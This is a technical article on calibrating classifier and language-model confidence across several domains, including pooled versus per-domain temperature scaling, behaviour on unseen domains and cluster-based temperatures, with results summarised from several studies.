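# Confidence calibrators fitted on several domains and how well they carry to new ones

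## Calibration, temperature scaling and unseen domains

A classifier that labels medical scans, or a language model that answers multiple-choice questions, assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it gives. The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, usually because they are overconfident. A calibrator is a small correction, fitted on labelled examples after training, that adjusts the confidence without changing the model.

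It matters where the labelled examples come from. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) imagine 20 hospitals that share one model for diagnosing brain scans. Each hospital is a domain, meaning a source of data with its own distribution, because patients and machines differ from place to place. The model's confidence should be well calibrated at all 20 hospitals and remain informative when a 21st joins. The 20 are source domains if the calibrator was fitted on their labelled scans. The 21st is an unseen domain because none of its data was used in the fitting.

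### Measuring calibration

For each input the model computes a logit, an unnormalised score, for each of $K$ options. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the confidence $\hat{p}$, and the option it belongs to is the model's answer $\hat{y}$. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as $P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1, where $y$ is the true label. Nobody can check that condition at every value of $p$ with finite data. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

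$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, acc is the share that are right, and conf is their mean confidence. A bin with a quarter of the answers, a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.75 adds 0.025 to the total.

ECE has two weaknesses that matter when the data comes from several domains. First, it depends on the binning. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, while Yu and colleagues used 100 on one dataset and 20 on two others, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. Second, it is biased upwards in small samples, because accuracy estimates are noisy in bins with few examples. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model and found that the 95th percentile of its ECE was about 0.05 with 681 questions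 and about 0.20 with 25. Splitting a test set into many small domains therefore raises the measured ECE even if the confidences are well calibrated.

Fitting a calibrator calls for a smoother measure, and the standard one is the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat{p}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an example $x_i$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its true label $y_i$. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.303 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Only the true conditional probabilities minimise the expected loss. Most studies fit calibrators by minimising NLL and report expected calibration error (ECE).

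### Temperature scaling

The simplest widely used calibrator has a single parameter. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{p}_T = \max_k \,\text{softmax}(z/T)_k$$

Three options with logits 3, 1 and 0 have probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at $T = 1$, and 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at $T = 2$. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 does the opposite. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature doesn't change their order, and the softmax preserves that order, so the top option and the accuracy stay the same.

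Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only correction that never changes a prediction, among all those that multiply the logits by a matrix and add a constant vector. A more flexible correction must therefore be nonlinear to avoid changing any predictions. One example is to let the temperature vary with the input.

To fit $T$, one freezes the model, runs it on a labelled validation set and picks the temperature with the lowest NLL. Mattei and Loureiro show that this loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a unique minimum as long as the model gets at least one validation example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fit pushes every confidence to 1. They also show that, at the minimum, the model's average loss on the validation set equals the average loss expected under its own tempered probabilities.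 This equality holds over the whole validation set but need not hold on any part of it.

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, was enough to calibrate a surprising range of image classifiers in experiments by Guo and colleagues (2017). It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 16.53% to 1.26%. Fitting a full matrix of weights, which includes temperature scaling as a special case, overfitted the validation set and gave an ECE of 25.49%. But these experiments assumed that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, which fails when a calibrator is applied to a new domain, such as a hospital whose data wasn't used to fit it.

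### How merged data misleads

The obvious way to calibrate with several source domains is to merge their labelled data and fit one temperature. This pooled temperature appears in papers as TS, set-level or global temperature scaling.

Suppose a model answers questions from two domains of equal size, A and B, always with confidence 0.8. It is right 90% of the time in A and 70% of the time in B. If the domains are merged, all the answers fall into one bin with mean confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8, so the ECE is 0. But the model is underconfident by 0.10 in A and overconfident by 0.10 in B, so computing ECE within each domain and averaging the results gives 0.10. Yu and colleagues formally define this average as the per-domain ECE, which weights every domain equally regardless of size.

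Fitting a pooled temperature can produce exactly this situation. Let the model choose between two options, with a top logit that always exceeds the other by 2.197. Its confidence is then always 0.9. For a constant margin like this, the NLL is lowest where confidence equals accuracy, which gives

$$T = \frac{2.197}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}$$

for accuracy $a$. Domain A, at 90% accuracy, needs $T = 1$, and B, at 70%, needs $T = 2.59$. The merged data has an accuracy of 80%, so the pooled temperature is 1.585.

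| | No calibration | Pooled temperature | Each domain's own temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in A (accuracy 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Confidence in B (accuracy 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| ECE on merged data | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-domain ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mean NLL per example | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.468 |

The pooled temperature removes all of the merged ECE but leaves the average per-domain ECE unchanged, because it halves the error in B and creates an equal error in the previously well-calibrated A. A system that accepts any answer above 0.75 confidence would accept everything from B, with 30% of it wrong, whereas a correct confidence of 0.7 would have sent all of B to a person. Separate temperatures give a lower NLL, but seeing this requires fitting them and comparing the results.

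Merging domains can hide calibration error but cannot add to it, because gaps of opposite sign within a bin can cancel. With equal-sized domains and the same bins, merged ECE is therefore at most the average per-domain ECE. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* illustrates this with a model that is overconfident about academic citations, underconfident about state capitals and perfectly calibrated overall. Real language models show the effect too. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, measured a merged ECE of 0.28%, although the ECE in each domain was between 1.1% and 4.0%.

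A calibrator that isn't told which domain an input comes from can do better than 1.585 only if it uses more than the logits, because the logits in the example are identical in A and B. It typically uses the feature vector, the model's internal numerical representation of the input. How the domains differ also matters. Much of the theory assumes covariate shift, where different inputs occur in different domains but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Under that assumption, B has lower accuracy because its inputs are harder, and a calibrator that recognises hard inputs can give calibrated confidence in both domains. The assumption fails if two hospitals would label the same scan differently, and then no function of the scan can be calibrated for both.

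### Testing on domains held out whole

A calibrator meant for unseen domains should be tested on whole domains left out of the fitting. Random splits make the test too easy because they put examples from every domain in both the fitting and test data. Khan and Misri tried both kinds of split on a small question-answering model, fitting one temperature per group of questions, with groups set by question type and number of options. With random splits, ECE averaged over the groups fell from 0.143 to 0.073. When they held out one of their seven question sets at a time, ECE fell only to 0.099. Across 33 versions of the model, fitting the temperatures improved calibration for 31 with random splits and 21 with a question set held out. The questions were synthetic and a language model had labelled them, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but I expect the gap to be at least as large on messier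 data.

In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) also separate the domains that train the classifier from those that fit the calibrator. (They use "source" for the training domains; here it means the domains that fit the calibrator.) Their smaller dataset, Office-Home, has pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles: clip art, art, product photographs and real-world photographs. They train the classifier on one style, fit the calibrator on two others and test on the fourth, in all 12 arrangements.

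The comparison then has four entries: the model with no calibration, the pooled temperature, the multi-domain calibrator under study, and an oracle temperature fitted on labelled data from the test domain. On Office-Home, Gong and colleagues measured an average ECE of 8.66% with no calibration, 6.80% with the pooled temperature and 3.94% with the oracle. This leaves a gap of 2.86 points between the pooled temperature and the oracle for a better calibrator to reduce. A temperature fitted only on the style the classifier was trained on gave 10.45%, which is worse than no calibration.

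The oracle is a reference, but other calibrators can get a lower ECE. Its temperature is chosen to minimise NLL on a small labelled sample, while ECE is measured on other examples. It also uses a single temperature, which a calibrator that varies by input can in principle beat. With clip art as the training style and product photographs as the test, the pooled temperature had an ECE of 3.22% and the oracle 3.32%, a difference well within the noise.

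Two related problems are easier because some data from the test domain is available. If that data is unlabelled, one can estimate how much more often each kind of input occurs in the test domain than in the fitting data, and weight the labelled examples accordingly. If it is labelled, one can fit a temperature on it. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) defends doing this for every new dataset as practical and requiring few resources.

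### Mixtures, domains in between and domains beyond

Unseen domains vary widely in difficulty. The easiest is a new mixture of known domains, such as a clinic whose patients come from the same populations as those of the 20 hospitals but in different proportions. A calibrator that is calibrated within every source domain is also calibrated on any mixture of them, because if predictions at confidence 0.8 are correct 80% of the time in each domain, they are correct 80% of the time in the mixture. The pooled temperature lacks this guarantee. In the example above, if 90% of the inputs come from B, accuracy drops to 0.72 while confidence stays at 0.8. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) extends the requirement of calibration within each group to overlapping groups, such as mathematics questions and high-school-level questions.

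A domain can also lie between known ones without being a mixture of them. Yu and colleagues test this case, though they do not describe it that way, on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. In their main experiment, they fit calibrators on the clean images and on severities 1 and 5, then test on the intermediate severities 2, 3 and 4. For a standard 50-layer network, the pooled temperature gave a per-domain ECE of 5.80% on the source domains and 5.70% on the unseen ones, so calibration was no worse on the unseen domains. On microscope images of cells, where each domain is an experimental batch and the batches have no such order, ECE for the same kind of network rose from 9.83% on the source domains to 13.78% on the unseen ones.

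Whether a domain counts as "between" others depends on how one describes it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all, and extrapolation as prediction outside it. When data has many dimensions, new points almost always fall outside the hull. Medium blur is between light and heavy blur in severity, but its feature vectors, each with thousands of numbers, may not lie between theirs.

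The hardest case is a domain outside the range of the known ones. Gong and colleagues order the Office-Home styles by realism, from clip art through art and product photographs to real-world photographs. With the pooled temperature, ECE was 9.96% and 7.47% at the two ends and 4.21% and 5.57% in the middle. With the oracle temperature, it was between 3.56% and 4.10% on all four styles, so the end styles are not much harder to calibrate when their labels are available. Most of the extra error comes from using a temperature fitted on the other styles, which fits Gong and colleagues' explanation that the end styles overlap least with the rest.

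Theory gives some reason to expect trouble on unseen domains and to take the pooled baseline seriously. In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) treat domain generalization as a game against an adversary who picks new test distributions by reweighting the training groups. They prove that extrapolation is computationally much harder than interpolation, and that minimising average training loss, or a noisy variant of it, is the best possible worst-case strategy for both. Their result concerns predictors in general, not calibrators, but fitting one temperature to pooled data also minimises average loss, with a single parameter. A multi-domain calibrator can beat it only where the new domain resembles the old ones in a way the calibrator can use.

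## What one shared temperature does across domains in language models

A pooled temperature is most likely to work when the test questions come from the same domains as the fitting data. Yan and Guo's Chinese Decision models are a large test of that case. Yan and Guo fine-tuned Qwen3.5, a recent language model, in three sizes (0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters) to answer questions with 2 to 16 options. Of the 13 million training questions, 10 million are general and 3 million are medical, while law and finance have only 24,000 each. The model assigns a logit to the letter of each option, so confidence and temperature work as they do in an image classifier.

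### Four known domains

For each size, Yan and Guo fitted one temperature on about 2,000 labelled questions kept out of training. Their test set has 304,822 labelled questions: 200,000 medical, 96,922 general, 4,300 legal and 3,600 financial. They later did the same with three "unified" models, which also pick out names and other phrases in a text. The table gives ECE in per cent, before and after dividing the logits by the fitted temperature.

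| Model | $T$ | Medical | General | Legal | Financial | Per-domain ECE | Merged ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1.108 | 0.17 → 1.13 | 3.03 → 1.69 | 5.70 → 4.03 | 1.50 → 3.06 | 2.60 → 2.48 | 1.07 → 0.28 |
| 2B | 1.075 | 0.73 → 0.24 | 3.01 → 1.93 | 3.78 → 3.28 | 1.98 → 1.86 | 2.38 → 1.83 | 1.49 → 0.64 |
| 4B | 1.025 | 0.35 → 0.21 | 3.25 → 2.89 | 1.65 → 1.33 | 1.40 → 1.77 | 1.66 → 1.55 | 1.26 → 0.98 |
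| Unified 0.8B | 1.133 | 0.36 → 1.02 | 2.84 → 1.02 | 2.32 → 2.29 | 1.13 → 2.37 | 1.66 → 1.68 | 1.12 → 0.43 |
| Unified 2B | 1.062 | 0.25 → 0.49 | 2.46 → 1.67 | 3.29 → 2.58 | 2.24 → 1.76 | 2.06 → 1.63 | 0.92 → 0.26 |
| Unified 4B | 1.099 | 0.16 → 0.90 | 2.84 → 1.56 | 2.45 → 1.69 | 1.51 → 1.44 | 1.74 → 1.40 | 0.97 → 0.14 |

In the first 0.8B model, one shared temperature cut ECE by 74% on merged data but per-domain ECE by only 5%, because medical ECE rose from 0.17% to 1.13% and financial ECE doubled. In the unified model of the same size, per-domain ECE didn't fall. General and legal ECE improved in all six models, but medical ECE got worse in four and financial ECE in three.

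In the first 0.8B model, the shared temperature reduced the average confidence error on general questions but increased it on medical ones. With no temperature, confidence was 3.0 points too high on general questions and correct on average for medical ones. At a temperature of 1.108, overconfidence on general questions fell to 1.4 points, but medical questions became underconfident by 1.1 points. General questions make up 31.8% of the test set and medical ones 65.6%, so these errors add 0.318 × 1.4 = 0.45 points and 0.656 × (−1.1) = −0.72 points to the merged gap. They partly cancel, leaving about −0.3 points, close in size to the merged ECE of 0.28%. Financial questions became underconfident by 2.0 points, but they have little effect on the merged gap because they make up only 1.2% of the test set.

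Some trade of this kind is unavoidable when domains differ, because the pooled fit minimises a weighted sum of the domains' losses:

$$L(T) = \sum_d w_d\, L_d(T)$$

Here $w_d$ is the share of the fitting data that comes from domain $d$, and $L_d$ is that domain's mean NLL. At the minimum, the weighted slopes sum to zero. So unless every domain has its minimum at the same temperature, at least one domain would have a lower NLL at a higher temperature and at least one at a lower temperature. A domain with a small share has almost no influence on the shared temperature.

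Yan and Guo did not fit a separate temperature for each domain, but we can roughly estimate from their figures how far apart the best temperatures are. In the 0.8B model, raising the temperature by 0.108 removed 1.6 points of overconfidence on general questions. If the effect is roughly linear, removing all 3.0 points would take a temperature of about 1.2, while the best temperature for medical questions is close to 1. The same method also gives about 1.2 for general questions in the 4B model. That model's confidence on financial questions was 0.4 points too low at $T = 1$, so the best temperature for them is probably a little below 1.

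Sampling error doesn't explain the losses in the 0.8B model. The 95% interval for the released model's accuracy is ±0.20 points in medicine and ±1.48 in finance, and the underconfidence after scaling exceeds these margins in both domains. The results for the smaller domains still warrant caution, since Yan and Guo give no intervals for the change in ECE from before to after scaling and trained each model only once. When they merged the 4B model's fine-tuning weights into its base weights, which alters the logits only through rounding, legal ECE at the same temperature rose from 1.33% to 2.02%, a bigger change than the temperature itself had made.

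All these errors are small in absolute terms. Yan and Guo's fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has an ECE between 0.2% and 3.4% in the four domains. Before this fine-tuning, the model's ECE on the same benchmark was between 29% and 49%, according to earlier measurements that they quote but did not rerun. Training on labelled questions from every domain removed nearly all of the calibration error, which left little for any temperature to correct.

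A domain's average can also hide poor calibration on some of its questions. The general questions include 3,151 about a product catalogue, on which the 4B model had an ECE of 22.6%, compared with 2.9% for all general questions. A single temperature for the general domain would not fix this. Yan and Guo recommend fitting a temperature per domain when the system knows a question's domain, and reporting per-domain ECE either way.

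### Moving a temperature to another task

All four of those domains were known in advance, so the experiment is a best case for a shared temperature. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test, in which a temperature was fitted on one dataset and scored on another. The test used four open models from 2023 or 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their developers had trained them further on human preferences, which often makes a model overconfident.

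Jin and colleagues fitted a temperature on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 general instructions with responses. They tested it on four-option questions from MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, which cover academic subjects, medicine and school science. They also fitted an oracle temperature on labelled questions from the test benchmarks themselves.

Their own method, CALM, retrains the model instead of correcting its outputs afterwards. It pushes the model towards more evenly spread probabilities on held-out inputs, while a second objective keeps it accurate on the training data. For the transfer test that data was again Alpaca. ECE is in per cent:

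| Model | No calibration | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM trained on Alpaca | Oracle temperature | $T$ from Alpaca | Oracle $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8 | 25.1 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 0.53 | 2.18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.85 | 1.42 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 1.48 | 1.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 2.00 | 6.44 |

The transferred temperature improved calibration for two models and worsened it for the other two. Averaged over all four, ECE was 17.1% without it and 17.0% with it, compared with 7.8% for CALM and 4.2% for the oracle. The best temperature differed between the two datasets by a factor of 1.3 for OLMo and 4.1 for Llama, a far wider spread than the rough estimates for the Chinese Decision domains. For a question with two options whose logits differ by 2.197, Llama's Alpaca temperature gives a confidence of 98%, while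 its oracle temperature gives 73%.

Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that a fitted temperature is specific to its dataset. They are probably right, but Alpaca consists of instructions and free-form responses, and they don't explain how they used it to fit a temperature for four-option questions. When discussing a different method, they mention a synthetic multiple-choice version of Alpaca in which the correct answer is always option A and the wrong options are trivial, and they reject it as invalid for that method. If the temperature came from this version, a value below 1 would be expected, because a model that gets nearly every fitting question right should have its confidence raised. The Llama result would then mostly reflect an unsuitable fitting set.

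Jin and colleagues suspect that a temperature may transfer badly even from suitable data because a single number is too restrictive. They retrained Mistral with a version of CALM that has one scale and shift instead of separate ones for each token in the vocabulary, and ECE was 31.4%, compared with 8.2% for the original version. But the separate scales also changed the model's answers and lowered accuracy from 59.9% to 51.6%, whereas temperature scaling never lowers accuracy. They also suggest that the temperature overfits its dataset, which seems less likely for a single parameter fitted on a reasonable number of examples. A simpler explanation is that the two datasets need different temperatures, as the oracle values indicate.

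CALM's lead over the transferred temperature is also less certain than it looks in the table. Jin and colleagues chose CALM's learning rates for each model by lowest ECE and don't name a separate dataset for that choice. Over three random seeds, CALM's mean ECE was 11.0% on Llama (standard deviation 8.5 points) and 14.9% on Mistral (standard deviation 12.1 points). Its results on Vicuna and OLMo were stable, but the transferred temperature did better than CALM on OLMo.

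This experiment used only one source dataset, which looks quite different from the test questions. A temperature pooled over several question-answering benchmarks might carry over better. It is also a fairer baseline for a method such as Thermometer, which predicts a temperature for a task it has no labels for.

### Refitting for every task

The oracle column supports the much simpler policy of fitting a new temperature whenever the task changes. The oracle had the lowest ECE on all four models. When Jin and colleagues trained CALM on questions from the test benchmarks, its ECEs were still higher than the oracle's, at 17.5%, 3.8%, 8.6% and 25.3% in the order of the table. Fitting the temperature took less than a minute, while training CALM took about two hours.

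*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* argues for refitting the temperature when answers are free text. Its experiments sample ten answers to each question from a model and group those that mean the same thing. The confidence in a group depends on the number of answers in it, the probabilities the model assigned them, or both. Temperature has more influence here than in multiple choice because it changes which answers the model produces.

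The study fitted one temperature for each of three question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD), using three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The fitted temperatures generally gave better calibration than the fixed values of 1 or 0.5 used in earlier work. They also did better than two more flexible corrections, one with a weight and a bias for every token in the vocabulary and one that predicts a separate temperature for each position in the text. The study's explanation is that a flexible correction can lower its loss by fitting common words that carry no meaning, while a single temperature has to suit the whole answer.

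The fitted temperature also made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is commonly measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With the simplest confidence measure, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.57 on SQuAD at a temperature of 1, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.78 at the fitted value. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.77, 0.83 and 0.85 at the same three settings.

The datasets also needed different amounts of correction. The unadjusted models were already well calibrated on SQuAD, where the passage containing the answer comes with the question, but poorly calibrated on the other two, where the model has to answer from memory. One temperature therefore probably wouldn't suit all three datasets, but the main comparison doesn't test this because each temperature is fitted and tested on data from the same dataset.

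Refitting the temperature for a new task requires labeled examples, which are often unavailable. A company that sorts its own support tickets can label a few hundred before launch, but the operator of a general assistant can't do that for every kind of question its users might ask, and may not know where one task ends and the next begins. Jin and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a robust language model should be well calibrated across many tasks without tuning for each one. Yan and Guo advise using a separate temperature for each domain, which is possible only if the system can tell which domain a question comes from.

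How much this matters depends on how many labels a good fit needs, and the answer may be fairly few. With a constant gap between two logits, as in the two-domain example, the fitted confidence equals the accuracy $a$ on the $n$ labelled examples. Its standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, this is 4 points with 100 labels and 1.8 points with 500. Real questions vary more, but even 100 labels would probably have calibrated Llama much better than the temperature from Alpaca, which left it with an ECE of 25%. A calibrator that works on unseen domains is therefore most useful for a task with almost no labels, or for a stream of mixed questions that nobody has sorted into tasks.

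## Grouping validation data into clusters with a temperature for each

Gong and colleagues sort labelled images from several domains into clusters of similar images and fit a temperature to each cluster. A new image gets the temperature of the cluster it most resembles, without anyone needing to know which domain it comes from.

### From feature vectors to temperatures

Once the classifier is trained and frozen, the procedure has three steps:

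1. Run the classifier on labelled images from the source domains and store each image's feature vector, taken from the layer just before the output.
2. Group the vectors with K-means, an algorithm that places $K$ centres so as to minimise the sum of squared distances between the vectors and their nearest centres.
3. Fit a temperature $T_j$ to each cluster $j$ by minimising NLL on its images.

The simplest way to treat a new image $x$ with feature vector $f(x)$ is to use the temperature of the cluster whose centre $\mu_j$ is closest:

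$$T(x) = T_{j(x)}, \qquad j(x) = \arg\min_j \lVert f(x) - \mu_j \rVert$$

With a single cluster, this method gives the pooled temperature. In the earlier two-domain example, A and B had identical logits but needed temperatures of 1 and 2.59. If their feature vectors form two separate clusters, each domain gets the right temperature. So does each image in a new domain that mixes A-like and B-like images in any proportion.

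The second variant fits a linear regression from each cluster's mean feature vector to that cluster's temperature, then applies it to the new image's feature vector. It can produce temperatures that no cluster has, which might help with images outside all the clusters. But Gong and colleagues use only eight or nine clusters, while their network's feature vectors have 512 numbers, so infinitely many linear functions fit the cluster temperatures exactly and give different temperatures for new images. Yu and colleagues avoid this shortage of data points by running their regression on individual inputs.

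Clustering also leaves fewer labels for each temperature. On Office-Home, Gong and colleagues calibrate on roughly 1,360 to 1,760 images, or about 170 to 220 per cluster, and their classifiers are right only about half the time. By the standard-error formula for a constant logit gap, the fitted confidence would be uncertain by 3 to 4 points in a typical cluster, but by only a little over 1 point with the pooled temperature. Separate temperatures are therefore worthwhile only if the clusters differ by more than this noise.

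### Overlap between the new domain and the old ones

Gong and colleagues justify using several domains with a bound on how much a calibrator's loss can change in a new domain. Let $p_C(x)$ and $p_U(x)$ be the input densities in the calibration data and the unseen domain, and let $w(x) = p_U(x)/p_C(x)$. Let $\ell_T(x,y)$ be the NLL of the example $(x,y)$ at temperature $T$.

The bound assumes covariate shift. It also assumes overlapping support, which means that any input that can occur in the unseen domain can also occur in the calibration data. Without it, $w(x)$ would require division by zero. Under these assumptions, the loss in the unseen domain is a reweighted version of the calibration loss:

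$$\mathbb{E}_U[\ell_T] = \int\!\!\int \ell_T(x,y)\,\frac{p_U(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{p_C(x)\,p(y \mid x)}\,p_C(x,y)\,dx\,dy = \mathbb{E}_C[w\,\ell_T]$$

The difference between the two losses is therefore $\mathbb{E}_C[(1-w)\ell_T]$ in absolute value. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the two factors, and because $w$ has mean 1 over the calibration data, $\mathbb{E}_C[(1-w)^2]$ is its variance:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_C[\ell_T] - \mathbb{E}_U[\ell_T]\bigr| \le \sqrt{\text{Var}_C(w)\;\mathbb{E}_C[\ell_T^2]}$$

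Gong and colleagues then replace this product with a looser sum, $\tfrac12\bigl(\text{Var}_C(w) + \mathbb{E}_C[\ell_T^2]\bigr)$. Only the variance depends on the unseen domain, and it equals

$$\text{Var}_C(w) = \int \frac{p_U(x)^2}{p_C(x)}\,dx - 1$$

This variance is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows quickly when the unseen domain has many inputs that are rare in the calibration data. Suppose 90% of the images in a new domain are hard and 10% are easy. If half the calibration images are hard, the variance is 0.64. If only 10% are, it is 7.11, and if none are, the ratio is undefined and the bound no longer holds. Adding domains to the calibration data helps by making it less likely that some kind of image is rare or missing.

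Clustering removes part of the remaining mismatch. If cluster $j$ holds a share $r_j$ of the calibration data and $q_j$ of the unseen domain, then for an input in that cluster

$$w(x) = \frac{q_j}{r_j}\,w_j(x)$$

where $w_j$ is the density ratio within the cluster. A separate temperature for each cluster makes the first factor irrelevant, since it no longer matters how common the cluster is. If the hard and easy images above fell into two clusters and looked alike within each, no mismatch would be left. Gong and colleagues argue that a new image is likely to match its nearest cluster better than the calibration data as a whole, but they don't prove it. K-means always supplies a nearest cluster, even for an image that is far from all of them.

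The bound also concerns NLL at a fixed temperature, while the experiments report ECE. It does still limit the extra loss from using the fitted temperature. If the losses on the calibration data and in the unseen domain differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at both the fitted temperature and the best one for the unseen domain, the fitted temperature's loss there is at most $2\varepsilon$ higher than the best one's, because the fitted temperature has the lowest loss on the calibration data. But the assumption of overlapping support is hard to defend for styles as different as line drawings and photographs. For such domains, the bound is mainly a reason to prefer varied calibration data, and whether clusters help has to be tested experimentally.

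### Results on Office-Home and DomainNet

Gong and colleagues use ResNet18, an 18-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet, in both experiments. On Office-Home, they use the 12 arrangements of four styles described earlier, with eight clusters. DomainNet is much larger, with nearly 590,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles: quick doodles (Quickdraw), infographics, sketches, clip art, paintings and photographs. There, they train on two styles, calibrate on three and test on the sixth, in all 60 arrangements, with nine clusters. The table gives average ECE in per cent.

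| | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 8.66 | 16.99 |
| Pooled temperature | 6.80 | 7.83 |
| Nearest cluster | 6.98 | 6.44 |
| Regression on cluster means | 6.94 | 9.34 |
| Average of the three methods' logits | 6.53 | 6.66 |
| Oracle temperature | 3.94 | 2.00 |

Most of the improvement comes from calibrating on several domains. On DomainNet, the pooled temperature removes 9.2 points of error, and the nearest-cluster rule removes another 1.4. On Office-Home, the nearest-cluster rule is slightly worse than the pooled temperature. It has the lower ECE on 4 of 12 Office-Home splits and 38 of 60 DomainNet splits. The small clusters on Office-Home may explain some of this difference.

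The regression was erratic, as expected from so few data points. When the training styles were sketches and photographs, its ECE on infographics was 27.6%, compared with 19.4% for no calibration and 9.7% for the nearest cluster. It did worse than no calibration in 11 of the 60 DomainNet splits.

Gong and colleagues instead emphasise a comparison with two importance-weighted methods that use unlabelled test images. The published ECEs on Office-Home are 15.39% for TransCal and 9.78% for weighted temperature scaling. Those figures come from other papers, which trained their classifiers differently, so the pooled temperature is the fairer baseline.

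Labelled domains can also be used to train the classifier. When Gong and colleagues trained and calibrated on the same three Office-Home styles and tested on the fourth, average accuracy rose from 51.6% to 63.4%, while average ECE stayed about the same at 6.95%. ECE differed widely between styles, at 3.35% on real-world photographs and 16.01% on clip art. Another option is to train the classifier to produce similar features across domains. On images from ten maps of the video game StarCraft II, this lowered ECE after calibration from 6.30% to 4.41%.

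### When calibration does harm

On Office-Home, the pooled temperature had its highest errors on the styles at either end of the scale from clip art to photographs. DomainNet shows a rougher version of the same U shape, with styles again in order of realism:

| Test style | No calibration | Pooled temperature | Nearest cluster | Oracle | Splits where nearest cluster beats pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
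| Quickdraw | 21.42 | 10.01 | 8.10 | 0.68 | 7 of 10 |
| Infographics | 23.99 | 7.39 | 7.91 | 1.81 | 4 of 10 |
| Sketches | 16.65 | 3.52 | 3.04 | 2.01 | 6 of 10 |
| Clip art | 11.63 | 6.83 | 6.06 | 2.51 | 6 of 10 |
| Paintings | 16.43 | 5.87 | 4.17 | 2.68 | 7 of 10 |
| Photographs | 11.82 | 13.38 | 9.35 | 2.33 | 8 of 10 |

The direction of the errors probably contributes to the U shape, along with the overlap between styles. On Office-Home, uncalibrated ECE falls steadily with realism, from 14.74% on clip art to 4.92% on real-world photographs, so less realistic images seem to need more correction. A temperature fitted on the other styles would then correct clip art too little and photographs too much, while errors on a middle style can partly cancel. This is an inference, because ECE does not show the direction of the errors.

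For photographs, the excess is large enough that calibrating the model gives a higher error than leaving it alone. When the test style is Office-Home's real-world photographs, ECE is 4.92% with no calibration, 7.47% with the pooled temperature and 6.49% with the nearest cluster's temperature. In the worst split, the model is trained on product photographs and calibrated on clip art and art. The pooled temperature raises ECE there from 4.59% to 10.83%, while the oracle would lower it only to 4.18%.

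The pooled temperature did worse than no calibration in 3 of 12 splits on Office-Home and 9 of 60 on DomainNet, and the nearest cluster's temperature did worse in 4 splits on each dataset. Gong and colleagues also report calibration gain, which is negative when a correction does harm. On Office-Home it is negative for exactly the same splits, so the harm isn't an artefact of how ECE sorts answers into bins.

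The harmful DomainNet splits have a common feature: Quickdraw is always among the calibration styles. A classifier trained on other styles is badly miscalibrated on these crude drawings, and a temperature that suits them is probably far too high for photographs. When photographs were the test style and Quickdraw was used for calibration, average ECE was 11.1% with no calibration, 16.4% with the pooled temperature and 9.6% with the nearest cluster. When Quickdraw was used for training instead, the pooled temperature and the nearest cluster were about equal, at 8.8% and 8.9%. (The classifiers also differ between these two groups, so the calibration data may not be the whole cause.)

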